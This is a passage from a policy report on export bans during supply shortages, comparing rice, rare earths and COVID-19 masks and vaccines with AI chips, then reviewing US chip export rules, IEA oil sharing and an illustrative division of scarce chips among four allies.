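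Even a successful WTO complaint can take years to change a country's policy, as the rare earth case shows. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained about China's export quotas in March 2012. China argued that the quotas conserved a limited resource, but the judges found that they favoured Chinese manufacturers. The final ruling came in August 2014, and China dropped the quotas in January 2015, more than four years after the price spike began. WTO rulings normally require a country to change its policy but not to compensate anyone for past losses, so a government can break the rules during a short crisis without paying anything.

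Enforcement has weakened since then. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments. A country that loses a case can therefore appeal and leave it unresolved. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after a panel ruled against its ban on nickel ore exports, and it kept the ban. Martin and Anderson concluded in 2011 that the WTO did not effectively limit export restrictions, and they argued for a collective agreement to do so. Many governments restricted exports of medical goods during the COVID-19 pandemic. Taiwan and South Korea are WTO members, but WTO rules would probably affect how they justified a chip ban more than whether they imposed one.

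### How AI chips compare

Bans are more likely and last longer when a few countries dominate supply, new capacity takes years to build, and buyers have no good substitute. An exporter also has to consider what other countries could withhold in return.

| | Rice | Rare earths | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main producers | Many growers, but few large exporters | China makes about 70 per cent and refines over 90 per cent | Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips; three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory |
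| Time to add supply | One growing season | Several years | Two to four years for a fab, or longer if machines are late |
| Substitutes | Wheat and maize, for some buyers | Few for the strongest heat-resistant magnets | Older chips and better software, at a cost |
| What other countries could withhold | Little that rice farming needs | Chips, machinery and access to markets | Machines, chip designs, memory and materials |

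On the first three counts, AI chips are at least as exposed as rare earths and much more exposed than rice. When rice prices rose in 2008, farmers in Vietnam's Mekong Delta harvested almost 1.4 million tons more than the year before, which helped end the crisis. No one could increase chip production that quickly after a ban. The OECD (2026) warns that when major mineral producers restrict exports, others often do the same, because production is concentrated and supply is slow to increase. Both conditions also apply to chips.

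But the countries that make the chips have less reason than a rice exporter to keep them at home. Indians eat most of the rice India grows, while Taiwan and South Korea use only a small part of the AI chips and memory they produce. A ban would cost the largest companies in Taiwan and South Korea most of their sales without giving voters anything they lacked. Taiwan would be more likely to restrict exports as leverage, perhaps to secure military support, though that would risk angering the government it relies on most. The United States has a stronger reason to keep chips at home, since its companies are the biggest buyers of AI chips and its designers sell them to the rest of the world.

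The threat of retaliation should restrain all of these governments. If South Korea withheld high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia could not finish its chips, but in response the Netherlands could stop servicing Samsung's lithography machines and Japan could withhold chemicals. In July 2019, Japan tightened export licensing for three chipmaking materials during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour. South Korean factories kept running and began to find other suppliers. Japan continued to approve some shipments, partly because its own electronics companies needed Korean memory, and lifted the controls in 2023.

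The same dependence can also spread a dispute. Between 2022 and 2025, American limits on chips and Chinese limits on minerals repeatedly followed each other. The two governments paused only after each had shown it could stop factories in other countries. When Dutch officials took control of Nexperia's decisions, China blocked the company's exports within days.

The threat of retaliation would do less to deter export bans if chip supplies were cut off. In a shortage, a country that bans exports risks losing its place in the queue for new chipmaking machines, which would limit its future growth. But if Taiwan's fabs had stopped, a government with working fabs elsewhere would care more about the chips it could make that month than about later growth. Fabs can run for a while on the machines and spare parts they already have, so the government might expect to gain from a ban well before retaliation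 hurt production.

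## Vaccines and protective equipment in the COVID-19 pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments faced severe shortages of masks and other protective equipment in early 2020 and of vaccines in 2021. Both times, they restricted exports within weeks, sometimes to close allies. Vaccines are a closer comparison to chips than rice or rare earths are, because vaccine makers, like chipmakers, depend on specialised suppliers in many countries.

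### Masks and respirators

China was the largest exporter of masks and protective clothing, and the first country to need them in large numbers. In the first quarter of 2020, it exported 12.5 per cent fewer masks and respirators and 22 per cent less protective clothing than a year earlier, according to *How COVID-19 Medical Supply Shortages Led to Extraordinary Trade and Industrial Policy* (Bown, 2022). Media reports accused Beijing of holding goods back, which it denied. The trade figures don't show whether it did, because more than a third of China's exported protective clothing came from Hubei, the province where the outbreak began, so exports would have fallen anyway.

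The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and India banned exports of medical masks the next day. France requisitioned all masks on 3 March, and Germany banned exports of protective equipment on 4 March. Both measures applied to other EU members, including Italy, which was about to enter a national lockdown. On 15 March, the EU restricted exports to the rest of the world, partly to persuade its members to supply one another again. By 23 April, 80 countries and customs territories had introduced export restrictions because of the pandemic, according to the WTO's *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020). Only 13 WTO members, counting the EU as one, had formally reported theirs.

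France's requisition overrode private contracts. Officials seized about six million masks in Lyon from Mölnlycke, a Swedish medical supplier that had already promised them to customers in seven countries, The Irish Times' *Coronavirus* reports. Mölnlycke ordered more from Asia to make up the loss, and France confiscated some of those too. France eventually released two million masks for Italy and Spain. Mölnlycke's *French export ban for face masks lifted* credits the Swedish prime minister, who had raised the matter with the French president. A Swedish source told The Irish Times that the company was now avoiding France. *Losing face* (2020), a European television report, describes a French manufacturer that scrapped an order from Britain's National Health Service.

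Some of the reported seizures may never have happened. A Berlin minister accused the United States of "modern piracy" over 200,000 masks that had supposedly vanished in Bangkok, but the American manufacturer 3M told German media that it had no record of the shipment, DW reported. Other seizures involved confusion over who owned the goods. Czech police raided suspected traffickers and seized 680,000 masks and respirators, about 100,000 of which turned out to be a Chinese gift to Italy, according to AFP (2020).

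### The American order to 3M

On 2 April 2020, President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act against 3M, a major maker of N95 respirators, which filter out at least 95 per cent of airborne particles. The White House's *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding 3M Company* directed the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to acquire as many respirators as it thought appropriate. The order did not mention exports, but the next day 3M (2020) disclosed that the administration had asked it to stop sending American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. The company warned that other countries would retaliate and leave the United States with fewer respirators than before. It had just obtained China's approval to ship 10 million respirators from its factories there.

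Canada could have retaliated, since it supplied the United States with gloves, test kits and material for N95 respirators, and nurses from Windsor, Ontario, crossed the border every day to work in Detroit. InsuranceNewsNet's *Trudeau says Canada won't retaliate for US mask export ban* reports that Prime Minister Justin Trudeau mentioned all of this while ruling out punitive measures. On 6 April, 3M and the administration agreed that the company would import 166.5 million respirators from China over three months and keep supplying Canada and Latin America.

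On 10 April 2020, FEMA published a rule that required its approval for exports of certain protective equipment. Manufacturers could keep supplying their regular foreign customers if at least 80 per cent of their American output had stayed in the country. A week later, FEMA's *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020) exempted shipments to Canada and Mexico, partly because sick workers there could interrupt American supply chains.

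The American export controls had little measured effect on Canada. Bown found that American exports of masks and respirators to Canada and Mexico were 26 per cent higher in the last nine months of 2020 than in the same months of 2019, though they might have risen more without the controls. The episode still damaged trust. In August 2020, Canada and the province of Ontario announced subsidies for a 3M factory that would make N95 respirators in Canada.

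### Buying vaccines before they existed

Rich countries ordered vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated in *Reserving Coronavirus Disease 2019 Vaccines for Global Access* (2020) that buyers had reserved about 7.5 billion doses by mid-November 2020. High-income countries, with 14 per cent of the world's people, had reserved 51 per cent of those doses.

These orders also helped create the supply. A vaccine maker normally waits for trial results before it builds a production line, because most vaccines fail. Bown (2023), in *The WTO and Vaccine Supply Chain Resilience during a Pandemic*, illustrates the cost of waiting with a simplified example. In it, the pandemic costs the world $1 trillion a month and would last another 24 months without a vaccine. Once a vaccine passes its trials, the maker needs three months to build a factory and 21 months to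 supply the world, and the monthly cost falls steadily to zero as people get their doses.

| | Total cost of the pandemic after the trials end |
|---|---|
| No vaccine | $24 trillion |
| Maker builds after the trials | $13.5 trillion |
| Maker builds during the trials | $10.5 trillion |
| Maker builds during the trials, at twice the size | $5.25 trillion |

The maker would sell about the same number of doses in each of the last three cases, so it has little reason to pay for the earlier or larger factory. Governments did have a strong reason to pay, and the United States spent $18 billion on vaccines in 2020, including some on candidates that its regulators did not authorise in time.

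A government that pays for a production line adds capacity that other buyers can use later, whereas one that only orders doses pushes other buyers back in the queue. The American contracts paid companies to install capacity early, but most also carried priority ratings, which put the US government's first 100 million doses or more, and the inputs for them, ahead of other buyers' orders.

This caused trouble abroad, because vaccine plants in other countries needed some of the same American filters, chemicals and plastic bags for growing cells. In March 2021, the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, said that American raw materials were running out (Tong, 2021, *Indian drugmaker says U.S. is hoarding vaccine ingredients*). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, accused Washington of banning their export. According to Bown, trade data later showed no such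 ban. But a foreign buyer waiting behind rated orders could easily mistake them for a ban, especially since the published contracts were heavily redacted.

It is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the shortage. ABEC, a Pennsylvania company that supplied the Serum Institute with equipment, told FreightWaves that the ratings had made little or no difference to its business. Bown (2022) suggests in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* that the ratings may have prolonged the shortage, because suppliers were banned from charging extra for rated orders and so had less incentive to expand.

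### Europe and India restrict vaccine exports

The EU began to control vaccine exports on 30 January 2021, after AstraZeneca warned that it would deliver far fewer doses than planned. AstraZeneca delivered about 30 million doses in the first three months of 2021, a quarter of what the EU said the company had promised. Companies with advance contracts to supply the EU needed a member state's permission to export vaccines, and the European Commission could object. Shipments to COVAX, the international scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, were exempt.

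In early March, Italy refused to let AstraZeneca send about 250,000 doses to Australia, arguing that Europe was short of vaccine and that Australia, which had few cases, did not urgently need it. By late March, the authorities had approved 380 requests, covering some 43 million doses, and refused only this one. That count may understate the scheme's effect, since a company that expects a refusal may not apply. In April, Australia complained that 3.1 million of the 3.8 million doses it had ordered from Europe had not arrived, and the Commission replied that it had blocked only one shipment.

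India's restrictions did far more damage. COVAX expected up to 90 million doses in March and April 2021 from India's Serum Institute, its largest supplier. In late March, as a second wave of infections spread, India stopped nearly all vaccine exports without announcing a formal ban. By May, the country was recording more than 4,000 deaths on some days. Deliveries to COVAX did not resume until late November.

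### Who received the vaccines

COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and to cover at least a fifth of the population in each participating country. It fell far behind:

| | People with at least one dose, high-income countries | People with at least one dose, low-income countries | Doses COVAX had delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Almost 1 in 4 | Fewer than 1 in 500 | About 38 million |
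| End of 2021 | About 3 in 4 | About 1 in 12 | Just over 900 million |
| End of 2022 | About 4 in 5 | About 1 in 4 | More than 1.8 billion |

India's halt on vaccine exports was only one cause of slow vaccination in poor countries. COVAX raised much of its money after rich countries had already placed their orders, so its orders were behind theirs in the queue. Later, some poor countries received doses close to their expiry dates or lacked the staff and refrigerators to use them quickly.

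Three modelling studies estimated how many lives fairer vaccine distribution would have saved. *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination* (Oliver Watson et al., 2022) fitted a model of transmission to death figures from 185 countries and territories, and estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. *Retrospectively Modeling the Effects of Increased Global Vaccine Sharing on the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Sam Moore et al., 2022) simulated sharing the available doses more equally among 152 countries. *Estimating the Impact of COVID-19 Vaccine Inequities* (Nicolò Gozzi et al., 2023) simulated 20 poorer countries having the vaccination rates of rich ones.

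| Model | What it changes | Extra deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | Every country in COVAX's aid programme vaccinates 20 per cent of its people by the end of 2021 | About 157,000 |
| Watson and colleagues | Every country vaccinates 40 per cent, the WHO's target | About 599,000 |
| Moore and colleagues | Countries share doses more equally | 1.3 million |
| Moore and colleagues | The same, and rich countries also keep their restrictions for longer | 3.8 million |
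| Gozzi and colleagues | 20 poorer countries vaccinate as fast as rich ones | 54–94 per cent of deaths in those countries |

The estimates differ so much mainly because they answer different questions. Watson and colleagues count gains in the countries that missed the targets, and even 40 per cent coverage is far below what rich countries reached. Moore and colleagues also count the extra deaths in rich countries that would have had fewer doses, and their highest figure depends on those countries accepting longer restrictions. Gozzi and colleagues mostly add doses without taking them from other countries, so their result includes the harm from having too little vaccine as well as from sharing it badly. All three teams have to guess how people would have behaved. The benefit would have been smaller if people in poor countries had mixed more freely once vaccinated.

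### How the shortages ended

The shortage of protective equipment ended mainly because manufacturers made more of it. By early March 2020, China had raised its output of N95 masks from 200,000 to 1.6 million a day, and in April its total exports of masks and respirators were nearly double their pre-pandemic level. Demand had grown even faster, so the price of those exports was about eight times what it had been in December. American subsidies for new factories came too late to help much in 2020. By May 2021, a group of 26 small American mask makers was warning that cheap Chinese imports would soon force them to stop most of their production.

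Vaccine output also grew quickly. Plants in the EU made more than 2.5 billion doses in 2021, India 1.6 billion and the United States about one billion, more than half of which it exported. The Serum Institute roughly quadrupled its monthly output between April and November, then stopped making its main COVID-19 vaccine at the end of December because it had about 200 million unsold doses.

Deals over inputs helped. In April and May 2021, the United States sent scarce materials to the Serum Institute and to CureVac, a German company. In June, it removed the priority ratings from three vaccines that American regulators had not authorised, which freed their suppliers to serve other customers sooner. But officials knew too little about foreign plants to direct supplies well. CureVac's vaccine performed poorly in its final trial that summer, so other plants could have made better use of the materials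 sent to CureVac.

Some countries probably kept their export restrictions mild because they depended on each other for supplies. *How COVID‐19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic* (Bown and Bollyky, 2022) maps where companies made each vaccine and its parts, and few countries could make one alone. In early 2021, American plants that bottled Johnson & Johnson's vaccine relied on a single factory in the Netherlands for the vaccine itself. Pfizer reportedly warned the EU that its Belgian plant needed fatty molecules called lipids from Yorkshire, which Britain could withhold if the EU blocked exports. The EU threatened several times to block exports to Britain but never refused a shipment.

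India also depended on American materials, but it halted vaccine exports anyway. Thousands of its people were dying every day, and its government evidently cared more about doses at home than about its reputation as a supplier. The countries that lost most from the halt were poor and had nothing to withhold in return.

### Would governments treat chips the same way?

If chip supplies were cut off, governments would probably restrict exports at least as quickly as they did in 2020. The United States already licenses exports of advanced AI chips, so it would need less preparation than FEMA did for masks. Foreign buyers could not rely on a signed contract or advance payment. Even without an export ban, they might lose their chips because priority orders placed with Nvidia would move them down the queue. Their governments might well respond as if Washington had imposed a ban.

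Alliances gave countries little protection in the first weeks of the mask shortage, but they helped afterwards. Canada got its exemption a week after FEMA published its rule, and Sweden got some of its company's masks released. In March 2021, the United States agreed to lend vaccine doses to Canada and Mexico before any other countries. An ally that makes something the exporter needs would be in the strongest position. For chips, the Netherlands and Japan fit that description much better than Australia does.

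In other ways, chips are likely to be harder to share than vaccines. Vaccinating people abroad can slow the spread of a disease and reduce the chance of a dangerous new variant, so it benefits the country that gives up the doses. Even so, rich countries shared very little until they had vaccinated most of their own adults. A government that sees a rival's compute as a threat would have no such reason to share chips, and might welcome the rival's shortage.

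A country also needs only a limited number of doses. Once most Americans who wanted a vaccine had received one, extra doses were worth little at home, and the United States exported or donated them. Frontier labs' demand for chips has no similar limit, so surplus chips might never appear.

Mask production took weeks to expand and vaccine production took months, and most governments lifted their restrictions as supplies recovered. A new chip plant takes years, so a ban on chip exports could last much longer and give other countries more time to retaliate. The pandemic suggests that paying for factories before demand is certain could shorten a chip shortage. The Serum Institute's unsold doses show that chipmakers' fear of a glut is reasonable.

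People can use chips remotely, which makes them easier to lend than vaccines. Italy would have permanently lost its 250,000 doses if it had sent them to Australia. A country with 100,000 AI chips could let an ally's hospitals and researchers use 10,000 of them over the internet for three months, then take them back. The lender would give up less and take less risk, although the borrower could lose access at any moment. Remote access would not help a rival, because a government that refused to sell chips to a rival would have the same reason not to rent them out.

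## Who gets AI chips abroad: home-first rules, country quotas and sharing among allies

A government that restricts chip exports without banning them has to choose which foreign buyers get the chips. In January 2025, the United States announced caps on the computing power that most countries could buy, but it dropped them before companies had to comply. Since then, it has made sales to China depend on supply at home and negotiated separate deals with friendly governments. All of these rules limit what a country may receive without guaranteeing it any chips, and allies would want guarantees if supply were cut off. The closest precedent for such guarantees is the oil-sharing system that the United States and 15 other countries agreed to in 1974.

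### The GAIN AI Act

In September 2025, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed giving American buyers the first chance at any advanced chip bound for China. Their GAIN AI Act was an amendment to the annual defence bill. The version in the Congressional Record, *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would have required a company with a Chinese buyer to publish the price and quantity and give Americans at least 15 business days to take the chips on the same terms. The company would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for that chip or a comparable one, that the sale would not create a backlog, and that the foreign buyer was not getting a better price. Without that certificate, the Commerce Department would have had to refuse an export licence. The same rules would have applied to sales to other countries under an American arms embargo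 and to countries hosting the military or intelligence facilities of an embargoed country.

If Nvidia had agreed to sell 10,000 chips to a Chinese cloud company, for example, American buyers might have claimed 6,000 of them within the 15 days. The other 4,000 could have gone to China only if no American buyer was waiting for a similar chip, and in 2026 one nearly always was. The backlog clause would therefore have effectively banned such sales during the shortage and lifted automatically when it ended, unlike India's rice bans, which outlasted the shortages that prompted them.

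The Senate passed the defence bill with the amendment by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Microsoft, which buys AI chips, supported the amendment, while Nvidia, which sells them, and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that the White House also objected because it feared the measure would undermine its plan to sell American chips widely and conflict with its recent deals on sales to China. The House version had no such provision, and the final bill left it out, MeriTalk reported.

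### The conditions on H200 sales to China

In January 2026, the Commerce Department put milder versions of the same ideas into a rule on chip sales to China. It had previously refused nearly all applications to sell chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers them case by case if the chip falls below two limits, one on memory speed and one on total processing performance (TPP). TPP follows from a simple formula:

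TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

An H200 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, below the limit of 21,000. Nvidia's B200, from the next generation (Blackwell), has a TPP of about 36,000 and does not qualify.

| | GAIN AI Act, as proposed | H200 rule |
|---|---|---|
| American buyers' first claim | 15 business days to take the chips on the same terms | None |
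| American orders | No backlog, now or foreseeable | No delay to any order, allowing for normal lead times |
| Production | No loss of capacity for Americans | No diversion of foundry capacity from Americans |
| Volume | No cap | China's total may not exceed half of American sales of the same chip |

The allowance for normal lead times weakens the rule. If every customer normally waits nine months for chips, a nine-month wait for an American buyer doesn't count as a delay, so the condition becomes easier to meet as the shortage gets worse. CNAS doubts that any company could credibly certify that it meets the production condition, because all AI chips draw on the same limited manufacturing capacity. The volume cap is also loose because it counts every American sale since the chip's launch. If Americans had bought two million H200s, Nvidia could send a million to China, even if most of those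 purchases were a year old.

Other conditions concern security. The chips may not go to military users, and the exporter must list any customers in China and seven other places who will use them over the internet. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment, so H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, have to pass through the country on their way to China. The day before the rule took effect, President Trump imposed a 25 per cent duty on imports of such chips unless they help build the American technology supply chain, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government takes its share as an import duty.

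Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and received approval for more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Far fewer seem to have arrived. In July, the official in charge of export controls told Congress there had been "very few shipments" of H200s, as FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026) reports. Beijing then began letting some in, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

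Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips between late July and late October, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large imports. China's policy therefore seems to have limited the trade more than the American supply conditions did.

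Congress may soon add an outright ban on some chip sales to China. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the new defence bill. One would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, even if no American buyers were waiting for them, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Another would require companies to track exported chips. The third would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and give allies 150 days to align their own controls, which would put pressure on the Netherlands and Japan.

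### Does a chip sent abroad cost the home country one?

Some direct evidence supports CNAS's argument that chips sold to China come at the expense of American and allied buyers. In March 2026, after uncertainty over the rules had stalled H200 sales to China, Nvidia moved manufacturing capacity at TSMC from H200s to its newest chips, Vera Rubin, which American companies had already ordered.

If high-bandwidth memory is the scarcest part, selling H200s to China takes more computing from American buyers than it gives China. An H200 uses six stacks of this memory and a B200 uses eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s, which would provide about 1.7 times as much computing as the H200s. If 3-nanometre wafers are scarcest, American buyers lose less, because the H200's logic die comes from an older production line.

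CNAS does not apply the same argument to allies. Most exported AI chips go into data centres that American companies build abroad, and those companies can use them to serve customers or train models wherever they like. American sites are also short of electricity, so some chips might sit unused if Washington kept them all at home. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, proposes keeping the most powerful clusters in the United States and its closest allies but supplying other partners with somewhat less capable systems, so that those partners do not turn to China.

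This reply is convincing for a shortage, when American companies can still use most of the chips they place abroad, but weaker if supply is cut off. A data centre in another country is subject to that country's laws, and France's seizure of a Swedish company's masks in 2020 shows that a foreign owner's contracts may count for little in an emergency. An allied country might then use an American company's chips for its own hospitals or army. Washington could threaten to withhold software updates and replacement parts, but it could not quickly bring the chips home.

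### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Biden administration tried to set worldwide limits on AI chip exports. A week before leaving office, it published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, which divided countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands | No cap |
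| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | A cap on each country's purchases |
| Third | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, as well as Macau | Almost no sales |

The standard cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027. Dividing this by the TPP of an H100, an earlier Nvidia chip with the same processing performance as the H200, gives about 50,000 chips. A country that bought B200s would reach the cap after about 22,000, since the rule counted computing power and not chips. There were several ways to get more:

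| Allowance | TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Equivalent in B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one buyer, per year, outside the country cap | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| A middle-tier country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| The same country after a security agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| One approved company from a middle-tier country, by the end of 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 141,000 |

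The largest exemption was for trusted operators from the United States and the other first-tier countries. Once Washington had approved its security, a company could build data centres in middle-tier countries without using up those countries' caps. But it had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company like Microsoft with a million chips could have placed up to 250,000 in the middle tier, with at most 70,000 in Poland. Poland would then have had the use of a large cluster controlled by an American company.

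Middle-tier governments objected to both the caps and the ranking. The rule put 10 members of the European Union in the first tier and left out the other 17, although goods are supposed to move freely within the EU's single market. Two European commissioners said on the day of publication that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Polish ministers complained that Poland, a close military ally, deserved better. Nvidia argued that the caps would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers.

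The rule's supporters could answer that smugglers were moving chips to China through third countries and that few middle-tier countries would have needed 50,000 chips soon. But the countries that did want more were those whose choice of supplier mattered most, and the cap could offend even the countries that were unlikely to reach it.

On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Companies would have had to start complying with most of it two days later. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

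### Country deals and new controls since 2025

The Trump administration turned to separate deals. In the same week, it announced a partnership with the United Arab Emirates. Egan reports that this included plans for the country to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Each year's imports would have been ten times the diffusion rule's standard cap for three years. The first approvals, in November 2025, were smaller. The Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips. An export programme that Trump ordered in July 2025 also promotes complete packages of American chips, models and software abroad.

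Deals let Washington ask for something in return, such as investment in the United States or distance from Chinese suppliers, and in a shortage it can ask for more. But buyers can't predict how many chips they will get or whether a neighbour will get a better offer. Under the diffusion rule, Poland at least knew its limit, even if it disliked it. Washington's current policy has also been more generous to China than the diffusion rule was to some allies. If all the chips that Washington had approved for China by November 2026 were H200s, they would amount to more than 17 times the cap that the rule set for a middle-tier ally.

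Export licences normally depend on where a chip goes, but a Chinese lab can rent chips in Malaysia as easily as in Shanghai. To close this gap, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* that the rule was Washington's first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to rented chips abroad.

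During a shortage, such a rule also frees computing power for other customers. A data centre in Malaysia that turns away a Chinese lab can rent the same chips to a Japanese or American company. The effect is similar to a small increase in allied supply.

China has proposed its own export controls, on AI technology rather than chips. On 16 October 2026, it published a draft list of 23 AI technologies that would need export licences, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models abroad but not access through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so foreign companies could keep using the Chinese models they have downloaded. A Chinese lab that wanted to run an unreleased model in a foreign data centre might need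 Beijing's permission for the model and Washington's for the chips.

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is the closest American project to an alliance over chips. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. Taiwan took part in the first meeting only as a guest. Members promise to cooperate on minerals, chipmaking, energy and data centres, but the declaration is not binding. CNAS wants the group to coordinate subsidies, because otherwise every government may spend on the same well-known bottlenecks and neglect less visible materials. Coordination would help prevent a future shortage, but Pax Silica has no common reserve and no agreed way to divide remaining supplies after a cut-off.

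### How countries agreed to share oil

In October 1973, Arab producers cut oil output and stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands, and importing countries competed for the remaining oil. In November 1974, 16 importing countries signed an agreement that created an oil-sharing system under a new organisation, the International Energy Agency (IEA).

Each member had to hold emergency reserves equal to 60 days of net imports, later raised to 90. Sharing would begin if the group lost at least 7 per cent of its normal supply. Every member then had to cut consumption by 7 per cent, or by 10 per cent if the loss reached 12 per cent. A single member that lost more than 7 per cent could also ask for help. Once the agency's staff found that a loss was large enough, sharing would start unless a special majority of governments voted to stop it, so one or two members could not block it.

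The agreement also contained a formula for dividing the oil:

supply right = normal consumption − required cut − the country's share of the remaining shortfall

Members covered the remaining shortfall from their reserves, in proportion to the reserves they had to hold. Countries with more oil than their supply right had to give some to countries with less than theirs.

For example, two members might each use 100 barrels a day. One imports all its oil, while the other imports 50 barrels and produces 50. An embargo then cuts the first country's imports by 20 barrels a day, or 10 per cent of the group's supply.

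| Barrels a day | Full importer | Partial producer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply after the embargo | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Permitted use after a 7 per cent cut | 93 | 93 | 186 |
| Drawn from reserves | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Supply right | 89 | 91 | 180 |
| Received or given up | +9 | −9 | 0 |

The full importer draws twice as much from its reserves because it imports twice as much. Both countries end up using 93 barrels a day, although the embargo hit only one of them.

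IEA members have never activated the full oil-sharing system. In 1979, the Iranian revolution cut the group's supply by less than 7 per cent, but oil prices more than doubled because companies and governments rushed to build up stocks. The system's trigger was based only on lost supply, so panic buying could not set it off. Sweden asked for help, saying its own loss was larger, but the agency did not start the sharing. International oil companies did some of the sharing themselves by spreading the shortage among their customers. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Saudi Arabia and other producers replaced most of the missing oil.

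The members came to rely on releasing stocks together, which they could do without reaching the 7 per cent threshold.

| Year | Cause | Release agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Gulf War | 2.5 million barrels a day, including some savings in consumption |
| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 60 million barrels |
| 2011 | War in Libya | 60 million barrels |
| 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | About 180 million barrels, in two releases |
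| 2026 | War in the Gulf and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz | About 400 million barrels |

Governments can agree to release oil stocks much more easily than they can agree to share oil. Each government usually contributes in proportion to how much oil its country consumes, and the oil then goes to whoever pays for it. Nobody has to decide which country deserves it or order a company to divert a tanker from one ally to another. The price falls for everyone, including countries that contributed nothing.

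Allies could not do the same with chips, because they have no stockpiles of new ones and, as explained earlier, stockpiles would be expensive to keep. A chip agreement would have to start with the part of the oil system that governments never used. It would also have to deal with a far larger loss. The oil formula assumed that cutting consumption by 7 or 10 per cent and drawing on reserves would cover most of the gap. Losing Taiwan's fabs could remove more than half of the allies' new chips.

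### Dividing 400,000 chips among four allies

In this example, which uses invented numbers, four allies normally receive a total of a million AI chips a year, and a cut-off reduces this by 60 per cent, to 400,000. The first country, roughly like the United States, designs the chips, uses most of them and has some fabs. The second, roughly like South Korea, makes the memory and has the remaining fabs. The third, roughly like the Netherlands, makes chipmaking machines. The fourth, roughly like Australia, buys chips but contributes almost nothing to making them.

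The allies could divide the chips by past use, by military need or by what each country contributes to chipmaking. The table assumes that a neutral panel puts the four countries' military needs at 60, 25, 3 and 12 per cent of the total, and their contributions to chipmaking at 40, 40, 18 and 2 per cent.

| Thousands of chips | Designer | Memory maker | Toolmaker | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
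| Normal year | 700 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Output of its own fabs after the cut-off | 240 | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| Share by past use | 280 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Share by military need | 240 | 100 | 12 | 48 |
| Share by contribution to chipmaking | 160 | 160 | 72 | 8 |

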